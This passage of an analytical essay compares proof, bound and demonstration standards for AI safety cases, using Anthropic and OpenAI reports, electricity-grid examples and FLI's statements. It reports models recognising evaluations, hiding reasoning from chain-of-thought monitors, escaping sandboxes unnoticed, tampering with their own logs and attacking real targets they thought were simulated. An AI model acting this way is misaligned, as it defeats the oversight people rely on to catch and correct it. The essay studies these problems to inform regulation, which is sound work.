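To test safeguards, Tomek Korbak and colleagues proposed in *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025) that testers build a model that deliberately tries to leak data and run it in a copy of the working environment. The developer measures how often the safeguards catch it. The developer must then argue that the real model would be no better at evading them than the testers' version, and that the safeguards work as well in daily use as they did in the test.

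Trustworthiness is harder to demonstrate because a model that behaves well only when watched can produce the same test results as one that always behaves well. Deference relies on AI advisers, so somebody has to establish that the advisers are trustworthy. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Such a review may catch errors of logic, but it is weak evidence that Claude models are trustworthy, because relying on it assumes that they are.

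### Affirmative safety

*Affirmative safety* proposes making this kind of argument a legal duty. Developers would have to present positive evidence that their activities keep each category of risk below a limit set by the regulator. The absence of clear signs of danger would not be enough. The paper quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Earlier flights had survived unexpected damage to the rocket seals, but Feynman argued that this did not guarantee the next flight would be safe unless engineers completely understood the damage.

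Evidence about a model's behaviour is stronger when the tests are more numerous, more varied and closer to real use. One suggested experiment, called sandwiching, checks whether a model has learned a task or merely how to please its teacher. A novice trains the model with feedback, and an expert then looks for answers that are wrong but would have satisfied the novice.

Another suggested test is for models that behave well only when observed. Researchers would prepare perhaps 100 models and train some of them to follow instructions only when monitored, without telling the developer how many. The developer would have to identify those models using inputs on which all 100 gave identical answers, so it could tell them apart only by examining their internal workings. Success would be good evidence that the developer's tools work, although a model that became deceptive by accident might look different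 inside from one that researchers made deceptive on purpose.

*Affirmative safety* combines evidence of this kind with numerical limits on risk, such as an illustrative 1 in 100,000 chance of widespread loss of control. It does not explain how a regulator would use a sandwiching experiment to judge whether a system meets that limit. Without such a method, the proposal is in practice a demonstration standard that puts the burden of proof on the developer.

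### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has begun to require something similar of itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", but concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

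A Chinese news report by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives the details. The documentation covers three technical areas:

- In training, staff look for faulty tasks on which a model could earn rewards by cheating, and track whether it changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
- For containment, they strengthen the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the model can reach, and keep records of its actions that nobody can alter.
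- In monitoring, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time.

Someone outside the training team then looks for weaknesses in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and presents both in a "dissent report". The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI must also have a plan ready to pause all affected training immediately if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

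OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, staff use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains its models offline and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An auditor could check the 35-second claim by giving the order and timing the response. It is much harder to judge whether all the safeguards together are sufficient, because that depends on what the model might try.

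OpenAI's guidelines give auditors enough access to check a safety case, but the company's executives decide whether training goes ahead. Some laws require developers to publish or submit safety evidence, and OpenAI (2026) has described how its practices correspond to rules in California and the EU.

### What carries Anthropic's conclusion?

Anthropic's August report shows what a developer's full argument can look like. It runs to 186 pages and covers several dangers. For misalignment in high-stakes settings, Anthropic makes eight claims:

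| What Anthropic assesses | Its judgement |
|---|---|
| Whether its models have strong abilities that they conceal | Unlikely |
| Expected harm from misalignment it knows about | Low |
| Whether a model has unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive | Very unlikely |
| Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that depends on context | Low |
| Whether catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment would be mitigated | Likely |
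| Whether catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment would be mitigated | Somewhat likely |
| Whether its analysis of possible threats is adequate | Sufficient |
| Risk that somebody deliberately engineered misalignment | Low |

The report's argument depends heavily on the judgement that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic thinks that if a model did have it, mitigation of the harm would be only "somewhat likely". The report spends about twelve pages arguing that no such model exists and less than a page on what would happen if one did.

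Four lines of evidence support that judgement. Experience with earlier Anthropic models and the company's alignment assessment of the models in question both suggest that such misalignment is unlikely. The company's deliberately adversarial training processes and the way it trained these models each suggest that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

As with the electricity agent's protections, these four reasons together make a strong case only if no single cause would make them all fail. One possible shared cause, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its case, is that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. That would weaken the alignment assessment and, to the extent that Anthropic judged its earlier models by similar tests, the evidence from those models. It could also weaken the separate claim that models are not concealing strong abilities.

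Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Three of the company's models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. The revision makes the assessment more credible because Anthropic was willing to publish a less favourable conclusion. But rating the risk "low" still means judging what is acceptable as well as weighing evidence. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. Within days, OpenAI introduced new safety practices because a different model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks.

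The same report shows how a safeguard argument can fail. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), those classifiers did not run on traffic from the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but had vetted many of them inadequately. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so the normal review system could not reveal the gap.

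Anthropic later had one of its models search every message people had sent in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. The search gives some reassurance about what users did, although it depends on the model's ability to recognise dangerous material. It doesn't show that the original safeguards were adequate, because a classifier can't catch anything in traffic that never passes through it, however well it does in tests. A safety case has to include evidence that the safeguards are switched on everywhere it assumes they are.

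### When a model recognises the test

Behavioural tests support a safety case only if the model would behave similarly in use. A model that can tell it is being tested, an ability researchers call "evaluation awareness", might behave differently. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). That figure alone does not discredit the test, because a model can consider the question without changing its behaviour.

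In Anthropic's more demanding measure, an investigator uses interpretability tools to look for signs inside the model that it treats a situation as a test. A judge model then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that this recognition was connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for the older Opus 5. The paper criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much recognition changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction, which leaves readers unable to tell how far to discount good safety results.

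Passing an audit could be much weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognise the audit. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model always passes the audit, while a dangerous one that does not recognise it passes 5% of the time. If a dangerous model never recognises the audit, a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 0.6%. If it recognises the audit half the time, and always passes when it does, a pass lowers that chance only to about 5.5%.

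Models can also mistake real life for a test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. AISI deliberately left the model's access to the real internet on, as was then its normal practice, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

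Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model believed nothing was real. This is sensible, given that the same belief had just led a model to attack real people.

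Better results from newer models are also hard to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether its successors behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. If the successors recognised it, their better scores do not show that they are safer in use.

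### Monitoring is becoming less reliable

A developer that cannot rely on tests may argue that it will catch misbehaviour as it happens. Companies commonly have one AI model monitor another's actions and chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes as it works. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a "core pillar" of the company's safety cases. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing, including whether it will cause harm. The same study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. They can solve more without writing anything down, and some kinds of training give them more control over what they write.

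AISI found the same trend in its own tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models leave content out in this way in ordinary use.

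AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The figure was 32% for the newest model AISI tested, which it identifies only by the code name DERWENT.

These percentages exclude refusals, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all runs. If all the remaining runs counted as attempts, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI had instructed the model to escape and was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so the result doesn't estimate how often the released product would escape from a well-built system. It is directly relevant to a control argument, though, because such an argument has to assume that the model may try to escape. A developer can no longer cite a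 monitor's success against last year's models as evidence that it will catch this year's models.

The companies report similar problems. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors. During a test, the model wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra had become significantly less monitorable and reported that its agents had tried to tamper with their own records. The agents' reasoning was still transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully falsified it.

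Monitoring still has value, and AISI considers it most useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. AISI's monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions. But AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood", and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that developers cannot yet guarantee that their agents will always behave as intended. A developer whose safety case depends on monitoring should therefore specify how often it will retest the monitor and what it will do if the monitor's performance falls.

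### Safety cases and confirmation bias

Engineers worried about the weaknesses of safety cases long before anyone wrote one for AI. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review published in 2009, found that it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Most of the people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork and lost the best chance to prevent the accident.

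The safety engineer Nancy Leveson generalised the criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away contrary evidence, a tendency known as confirmation bias. Leveson proposed that engineers instead try to show that the system is *unsafe*, by working out how it could cause each kind of accident. She also pointed out that most writing on safety cases was opinion or advice on preparing them, and that few people had studied whether safety cases work.

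AI companies have strong reasons to conclude that their systems are safe, because finding otherwise can delay a product worth billions of dollars. The usual remedy is to have an independent reviewer challenge that conclusion, but the reviewer's sign-off alone is not enough. QinetiQ, a defence company, was the independent adviser on the Nimrod aircraft's safety case, and Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had failed to do that job properly. Even a careful AI auditor could fail in the same way if they see only the company's own account or the company can suppress their findings.

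A regulator can also require an argument that the system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that their writers would concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators consider a separate risk case alongside the developer's safety case. OpenAI's dissent report is similar, and it is harder to ignore because the training team must answer it. But its author is an OpenAI employee, and a critic chosen and paid by a regulator would have more freedom to object.

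Developers can also state how confident they are in each step. Anthropic describes the mitigation of harm from pervasive misalignment as "somewhat likely", which helps readers see where the argument is weakest. Some engineers would also give every claim a number and calculate an overall confidence from those numbers. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, two NASA researchers, reviewed the proposed methods in 2017 and found that they could give implausible results. They saw little evidence that practising engineers would get trustworthy answers this way. If the electricity company is 80% sure that its simulator is accurate, the regulator should ask why it has doubts before using that figure in a calculation.

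## If a developer meets one standard, has it met the others?

Meeting one of the three standards does not by itself meet either of the others. A developer that has proved its system safe still needs evidence that the proof's assumptions hold before it can state a probability of harm, and a short calculation shows how strong that evidence must be.

### From a proof to a probability

Let H be the harm, and let A mean that every assumption behind the proof holds for the period in question. The theorem makes H impossible when A holds. Then:

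P(H) = P(H | A) × P(A) + P(H | not A) × P(not A)

≤ 0 × P(A) + 1 × P(not A) = P(not A).

The first line splits the probability of harm into two cases, one where all the assumptions hold and one where at least one fails. The theorem rules out harm in the first case, so the second line uses 0 for the probability of harm there. It uses 1, the largest possible probability, for the other case. The probability of harm is therefore at most the probability that some assumption fails.

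*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that scientists who report that a disaster is impossible have shown only that it is impossible if their argument is sound, so the disaster may still have some probability. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) applies the same reasoning to computer programs. If a "perfect" program is one that never fails however long it runs, the chance of a failure cannot exceed the chance that the program is imperfect.

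Suppose the electricity company has proved the stronger of its two theorems, that no command can take the network out of the states in which every district has power and no line is overloaded. The network starts the year in such a state, and the proof depends on four assumptions:

- every command passes through the filter
- the chip runs the filter as written
- the mathematical model of the network is accurate
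- demand stays within the expected range

If engineers estimate that each of the four assumptions has a 0.5% chance of failing during the year, the chance that at least one fails is at most 4 × 0.5% = 2%. The company can therefore claim only that the yearly blackout risk is at most 2%, which is 200 times the limit of 1 in 10,000. Checking the proof again would not lower this figure, because it comes entirely from doubt about the assumptions.

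This addition is valid whether or not the failures are related. If they are independent, the exact figure is 1.99%, and if a single cause produces all four together, it is 0.5%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the general rule, which Patrick Suppes established in 1966, that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. It can equal that sum, so the company cannot claim less than 2% unless it knows something about how the failures overlap.

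A bound of one in a million would require the four doubts to add up to no more than one in a million. Split equally, each could be at most one in 4 million, which is 20,000 times smaller than 0.5%. If the company removed all doubt about three assumptions and left the fourth at 0.5%, its bound would still be 5,000 times too high.

Rushby estimates how low such doubts can get for a small, simple safety program. With careful checking, an assessor might put the chance that engineers wrote the formal statements incorrectly at about 1 in 10,000, the chance of a gap in the analysis at about the same, and the chance that the proof software accepted a false theorem at 1 in 100,000. These add up to about 1 in 4,800. Rushby leaves open whether anyone could credibly claim 1 in a million. The estimate excludes the chance that engineers chose the wrong requirements, which Rushby thinks is the main source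 of failure in safety-critical systems.

The 2% is an upper limit, and the true risk may be much lower, since a failed assumption would not necessarily cause a blackout. If the company could show that only one such failure in a hundred causes a blackout, the limit would fall to 1 in 5,000. But the one-in-a-hundred figure would have to come from tests or expert judgement, because the theorem applies only when the assumptions hold.

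Some assumptions also become more likely to fail the longer the system runs. Demand could leave its expected range on any day, for example, whereas the filter's design is either right or wrong from the start. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model has a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for n steps will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the agent sends a command every minute and ε is one in a million, the proof guarantees only a 59% chance that the property holds for a full year (525,600 commands).

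A developer might instead prove that the chance of a blackout in the model is at most q. The same algebra then gives P(H) ≤ q + P(not A). If there is a 2% chance that the assumptions are wrong, the bound is just above 2% even when q is one in a million.

### A proof can make a number smaller

The calculation is more encouraging when a verified part guards an unverified one. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a complex component, for which an assessor can claim only a failure rate, paired with one so simple and thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect. The agent and its filter are a similar pair. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 10 chance of sending a dangerous command in a given year, and an assessor puts the chance that the filter is imperfect at 1 in 10,000. The chance that a dangerous command reaches the switches that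 year is then at most the product of the two, or 1 in 100,000.

Multiplying two failure rates would be unsafe here, because both parts might fail on the same difficult day. Whether the filter is perfect, meaning that it never lets anything dangerous through, is different because that is already settled before the difficult day arrives. The assessor can still get both numbers wrong for the same reason, such as trusting an inaccurate table of line capacities.

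### From tests to a number

A low bound does not show that a property always holds. Suppose the agent has no filter and sends an unlisted command whenever two particular meters show one rare pair of readings, which happens about once in 50,000 years. The company could meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year even though the claim that the agent never sends an unlisted command is false.

Successful tests support a bound only if the tests resemble real use. If the agent gets through 3,000 calm days without a failure, the 3/n rule puts its failure rate below 1 in 1,000 days with 95% confidence. But if one day in a hundred is stormy and the agent fails in every storm, its true rate is 1 in 100. Rushby therefore requires testers to choose cases with exactly the probabilities they have in real operation, and thinks this can measure failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000. Real use can also change after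 the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers may behave more aggressively around self-driving cars after getting used to them.

Aviation regulators nevertheless accept failure rates far lower than any test could establish. DO-178B, the set of aircraft software guidelines that Rushby describes, sets 57 assurance tasks for software whose failure would be "major", 65 for "hazardous" and 66 for "catastrophic". The corresponding limits on the failure rate are about 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion per flight hour. Rushby asks why eight more tasks should make software a hundred times safer, and why one more after that should make it another hundred times safer.

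*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) answers that engineers do not rely on testing alone. They start with good reason to believe that the software has few or no critical faults, and the safety record of commercial aircraft supports that confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that advanced AI has no equivalent standard linking the amount of assurance work to a level of risk. An AI developer that completed 66 careful assurance tasks would have demonstrated something about safety, but nobody could yet convert it into a failure rate.

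### What a safety case may contain

A safety case can include a proof, a number, both or neither. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies, mostly about AI, and found evidence ranging from formal proofs and probabilistic models to tests, expert opinion and records of real use. The most common form was a conditional claim, such as "safe within these operating limits", supported by tests. Many of the cases that argued a system was "no worse than" some alternative neither set a numerical threshold nor established that the alternative was safe. A regulator therefore has to read a safety case to find out which of the other standards, if any, it could also meet.

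Turning a persuasive safety case into a number can be discouraging. Barrett and colleagues examined part of a case about cyberattacks, in which the developer claims that it would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The claim depends on seven components. Adding up the doubts, as with the four assumptions above, they found that 95% confidence in the claim would require about 99.3% confidence in each component. They expected that to be extremely difficult for any of them, and this was only a fragment of a much larger case. (They list independence among the method's assumptions, but the limit holds without it.)

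According to Barrett and colleagues, a developer can claim that its system poses no cyber risk, with little confidence in the argument, or that the chance of damage above a certain size is no more than some percentage, with more confidence. The weaker claim may be more useful to a regulator. Barrett and colleagues also report that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that developers who want to establish a probability include it in the claim and argue for it directly, because a number calculated afterwards from confidence in each step of the argument is often unreliable.

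### What counts as "guaranteed safe"

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI covers more than proof. A system qualifies if a world model, a specification and a verifier together produce a quantitative safety guarantee, which may be a proof certificate, a probabilistic bound, an asymptotic guarantee or something comparable. The specification should express the risks society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation, and the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification.

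An asymptotic guarantee describes what happens as computation continues without limit. For example, a program that searches for storms in which the electricity agent fails might be guaranteed to try every possible storm eventually, but after a week it may have tried almost all of them or almost none. Unless the company can also say how much of the search remains, a regulator with a deadline learns little more than it would from ordinary tests.

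The paper's appendix defines the guarantee more formally. A specification gives each system a value between 0 and 1 in each world model. For the electricity agent, this could be the probability of a year without a blackout. The verifier calculates or estimates the value, and the system is guaranteed safe if the result falls within a permitted range. A regulator could permit only the value 1, or anything from 0.9999 upwards. A system can therefore be "guaranteed" safe without being "proved" safe, and either result depends on the world model.

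The paper also includes the demonstration standard. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that high confidence in a system requires a "positive safety case providing quantifiable guarantees", which may use tests, theory or both. The self-driving car's million failure-free miles would count towards such a case, but they would not make the car guaranteed safe under the paper's definition, which also requires a world model and a verifier.

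They grade each of the three components separately, according to how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions left implicit in the training | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
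| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything that people might want, in every situation |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a method certain to cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

A standardised set of tests is only a level 2 verifier. According to the paper, strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10. An asymptotic guarantee at level 6 or 7 could therefore satisfy the definition's wording and still be too weak. Level 9 includes any sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and the paper treats a formal proof as the case in which that bound is zero.

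The simple filter theorem, which states that only approved commands reach the switches, rates highly on two of these scales. It holds whatever happens on the network, which arguably puts its world model at level 5, and its two-line proof puts the verifier at level 10. But its specification is only at level 3, so an approved command can still black out a town.

### One scale or different kinds of claim?

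Dalrymple and colleagues describe safety assessments as a spectrum, from cheap methods with weak assurances, such as evaluations, to expensive ones with strong guarantees. On this reading, proofs rank highest, followed by bounds and then tests. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly treats formal verification as a special case of quantitative assurance, with a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions", though it says current methods cannot provide strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. Probability theory offers some support for this view, since one can treat "true" and "false" as probabilities of 1 and 0.

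According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Alfred Tarski and Ernest Adams observed that probabilities do not combine as truth values do. If a company proves two properties from the same assumptions, it has also proved that both hold together. But if two failures each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs could be anywhere from 1 to 2 in 10,000, depending on how much they overlap. A regulator therefore needs information about that overlap to combine the bounds exactly.

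The standards also differ in subject. For example, the electricity company's filter theorem is about commands, while its bound is about blackouts. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can express the confidence a safety case provides. They would also consider what counts against the case and which doubts remain.

The single scale works well for comparing verifiers when the specification and world model stay the same. If engineers have agreed on both, a proof that a blackout cannot happen is better than a proof that its probability is below 1 in 10,000. The scale works badly for comparing whole systems. The electricity company's theorem, with 2% doubt about its assumptions, supports a much weaker claim about blackouts than a well-justified bound of 1 in 10,000, even though the theorem ranks higher on the scale. Dalrymple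 and colleagues' grading uses three scales and has no rule for trading one against another. A law has to apply to whole systems, so it is safer to treat the standards as different kinds of claim and specify which one a developer must meet.

### Three electricity agents

Three hypothetical regions, Ashby, Brook and Carrow, each want to install an electricity agent. In all three, the bound standard requires a blackout risk below 1 in 10,000 per network per year.

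Ashby's agent meets the proof standard because a checked theorem shows that only approved commands can reach the switches. If the filter is properly installed, even an attacker who takes over the agent cannot make it send anything outside the approved list. But the agent fails the bound standard, because simulations suggest that approved commands sent at the wrong moment would cause a regional blackout about once in 20 years, 500 times the allowed rate. To reduce that risk, the regulator can require the company to shorten the list or allow some commands only at certain levels of demand.

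Brook's agent misbehaves when two meters show a rare pair of readings. Its engineers justify a total blackout risk of 1 in 20,000 a year, so it meets the bound standard, but the known exception means it fails the proof standard. Customers face little risk as long as those readings arise only by chance, but an attacker who discovers the fault and can falsify both meters could trigger it at any time. A proof covering every possible reading would also have covered falsified ones, so the regulator has good reason to ask Brook for a filter even though its blackout risk is low enough.

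Carrow's agent has worked alongside human operators on ten networks for three years without a blackout. The company has held drills and submitted a careful safety case, and the regulator has approved the agent for use while operators are on duty. The agent therefore meets the demonstration standard. It does not meet the bound standard, because 30 network-years without a blackout support a limit of only about 1 in 10 on the yearly chance of one, which is a thousand times too weak. The regulator learns that the agent copes with ordinary conditions and that the staff can take over from it, but very little about how it would handle a once-in-a-century storm. If the company later wants to run the agent without operators, it will need a new safety case, because the regulator approved a system that included them.

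## Where do FLI's texts move from one standard to another?

Ashby's regulator would be wrong to read the company's theorem about commands as a limit on blackouts. Readers of FLI's texts can easily make the same kind of mistake, because FLI and its leaders sometimes name one standard and then argue as if they had named another. They do so in four ways:

- "Prove" changes from its mathematical sense to its courtroom sense.
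- A demand for a proof weakens, within one sentence, to a demand for a number.
- "Guarantee" comes to cover every kind of evidence.
- A proof of one property, such as accepting shutdown, passes for a proof of safety.

Some of these shifts are loose wording that a regulator could ignore. Others would change what a developer has to submit, or when.

FLI's policy papers, open letters and model bills state the institute's position. Tegmark was FLI's president in 2023 and now chairs it, but his papers and talks on provable safety are his own work and do not commit FLI. His work and FLI's sometimes overlap. In the FLI podcast episode *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023), from the month before the Bletchley summit, Omohundro discussed the paper he had written with Tegmark. FLI cited that paper in its 2025 standards.

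### When "prove" means "persuade"

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made its best-known demand in *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023. The letter called on laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. During that time, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which should ensure that systems following them are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase that uses the language of criminal trials. A footnote cites as legal precedent a principle of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk".

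"Beyond a reasonable doubt" describes how sure a judge must be, whereas the footnote's "unreasonable risk" describes how large the risk may be. These are compatible, since an auditor could be sure beyond reasonable doubt that the electricity agent's blackout risk is reasonable. But someone who skipped the footnote would expect near-certainty that nothing will go wrong, and the OECD principle allows some risk. The wording is FLI's own. According to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI staff wrote the letter after consulting experts such as the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signatories had no part in drafting it. With or without the footnote, outside experts would audit the protocols and judge the result, so this is the demonstration standard.

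The change of sense has larger consequences in the 2023 paper by Tegmark and Omohundro. They compare a machine-checked proof with a drug company's duty to prove its case to FDA experts. A law based on that comparison would set up a panel of experts, and developers would send it test results. But a legislator who followed the paper's next sentence would require hardware that runs only code with a formal proof, and test results would not meet that requirement.

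FLI's president, Max Tegmark, raised the certainty he required over the course of his evidence to the US Senate on 24 October 2023. Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*, first proposed independent audits and licences for highly capable general-purpose systems. Auditors would check that a system posed no "undue risk" and that its expected benefits outweighed its harms. The developer would bear "the burden of proving suitability for deployment". He took this to mean that nobody should license uncontrollable AI until "we can be absolutely certain" that sufficient protocols exist to keep it in check. By the end he called for systems that are "provably safe and controllable, where the benefits outweigh the risks".

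That last phrase is loose, because a system proved safe in the strict sense would leave few risks to outweigh. "Absolutely certain" makes the condition a permanent ban in practice, because no developer could ever satisfy it. No audit can provide absolute certainty, and Tegmark had defined uncontrollable AI as systems that people cannot effectively control.

A week later, FLI said on its summit page that companies "must prove the safety of their experiments". *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) calls on governments to require risk assessments before deployment, informed by internal and third-party audits that test for dangerous capabilities, controllability and ethical alignment. A system that failed its audit could not be deployed. Companies would also need a licence for large training runs, and to get one they would have to "demonstrate compliance" with safety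 precautions. None of this involves a theorem, so "prove" here means "persuade an auditor". Others also use the word this way, and a UK parliamentary report is similarly ambiguous.

The summit slogan and the detailed recommendations differ on timing. Under the slogan, a company has to prove safety before it develops an advanced system, whereas the recommended audits come before deployment, when the system already exists. Only the licence comes earlier, and a company can take every required precaution and still run an unsafe experiment.

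The drug comparison recurs throughout these texts, but the evidence it is meant to justify keeps changing:

| Text | What the drug comparison supports | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, 2023 | Hardware that runs only code with a machine-checked proof | Proof |
| FLI's safety policy, October 2023 | Laboratories satisfying government-appointed experts, at every level that needs approval | All three |
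| Tegmark's talk, December 2023 | A ban on AGI without numerical safety bounds | Bound |
| FLI's tiered standards, February 2025 | A limit on the risk of major harm | Bound |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Tests of how chatbots affect mental health | Demonstration |

People therefore cannot tell from the comparison which standard they are supporting. The Future of Life Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* avoids this problem by calling only for "sensible safety standards" like those for airlines and pharmaceutical companies, but it does not specify what form the evidence should take.

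### From impossible harm to a percentage

Tegmark explained the two senses of "provable" in a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, on 9 December 2023. He meant that the laws of physics should make the harm impossible, even for a superintelligent adversary, rather than "the weak sense of persuading some judge". This goes further than formal verification, which shows only that something cannot happen in a mathematical model. His example, the verified addition program, was much more modest.

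When Tegmark turned to policy, he said that "AGI without provable safety bounds, without quantitative safety bounds at least, should be illegal". He likened this to the law against selling drugs with no quantitative bounds on how many patients will have side effects. Such a bound permits harm to some share of patients, so his proposed law would allow harm up to some percentage, although he had begun by asking for it to be impossible.

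This shift would change what a developer has to show. Less than six weeks earlier, FLI had published its policy requiring formal verification for any system with the potential to enable AGI. Under Tegmark's fallback, the developer of such a system could instead submit a risk estimate, which is what FLI required one level lower. Tegmark named no figure, so taken literally, any estimate would be enough. A laboratory could provide a quantitative bound by reporting that its AGI had at most a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Tegmark would presumably reject that bound, but a law would have to specify a maximum risk to rule it out.

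He was short of time, with only seconds left soon afterwards, so his exact words shouldn't be given too much weight. He also ended by inviting the audience to discuss "provable safety or just more broadly, quantitative safety bounds". This suggests that he sees a proof as the strictest kind of quantitative bound, a view that also appears in the guaranteed safe AI paper he later co-wrote. If so, he was naming a wider category and had not changed his mind. Either way, a company that may submit a proof or an estimate will usually choose the cheaper one.

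FLI did not adopt the fallback as policy. Its 2025 standards still required formal verification for AGI.

### One word for every kind of evidence

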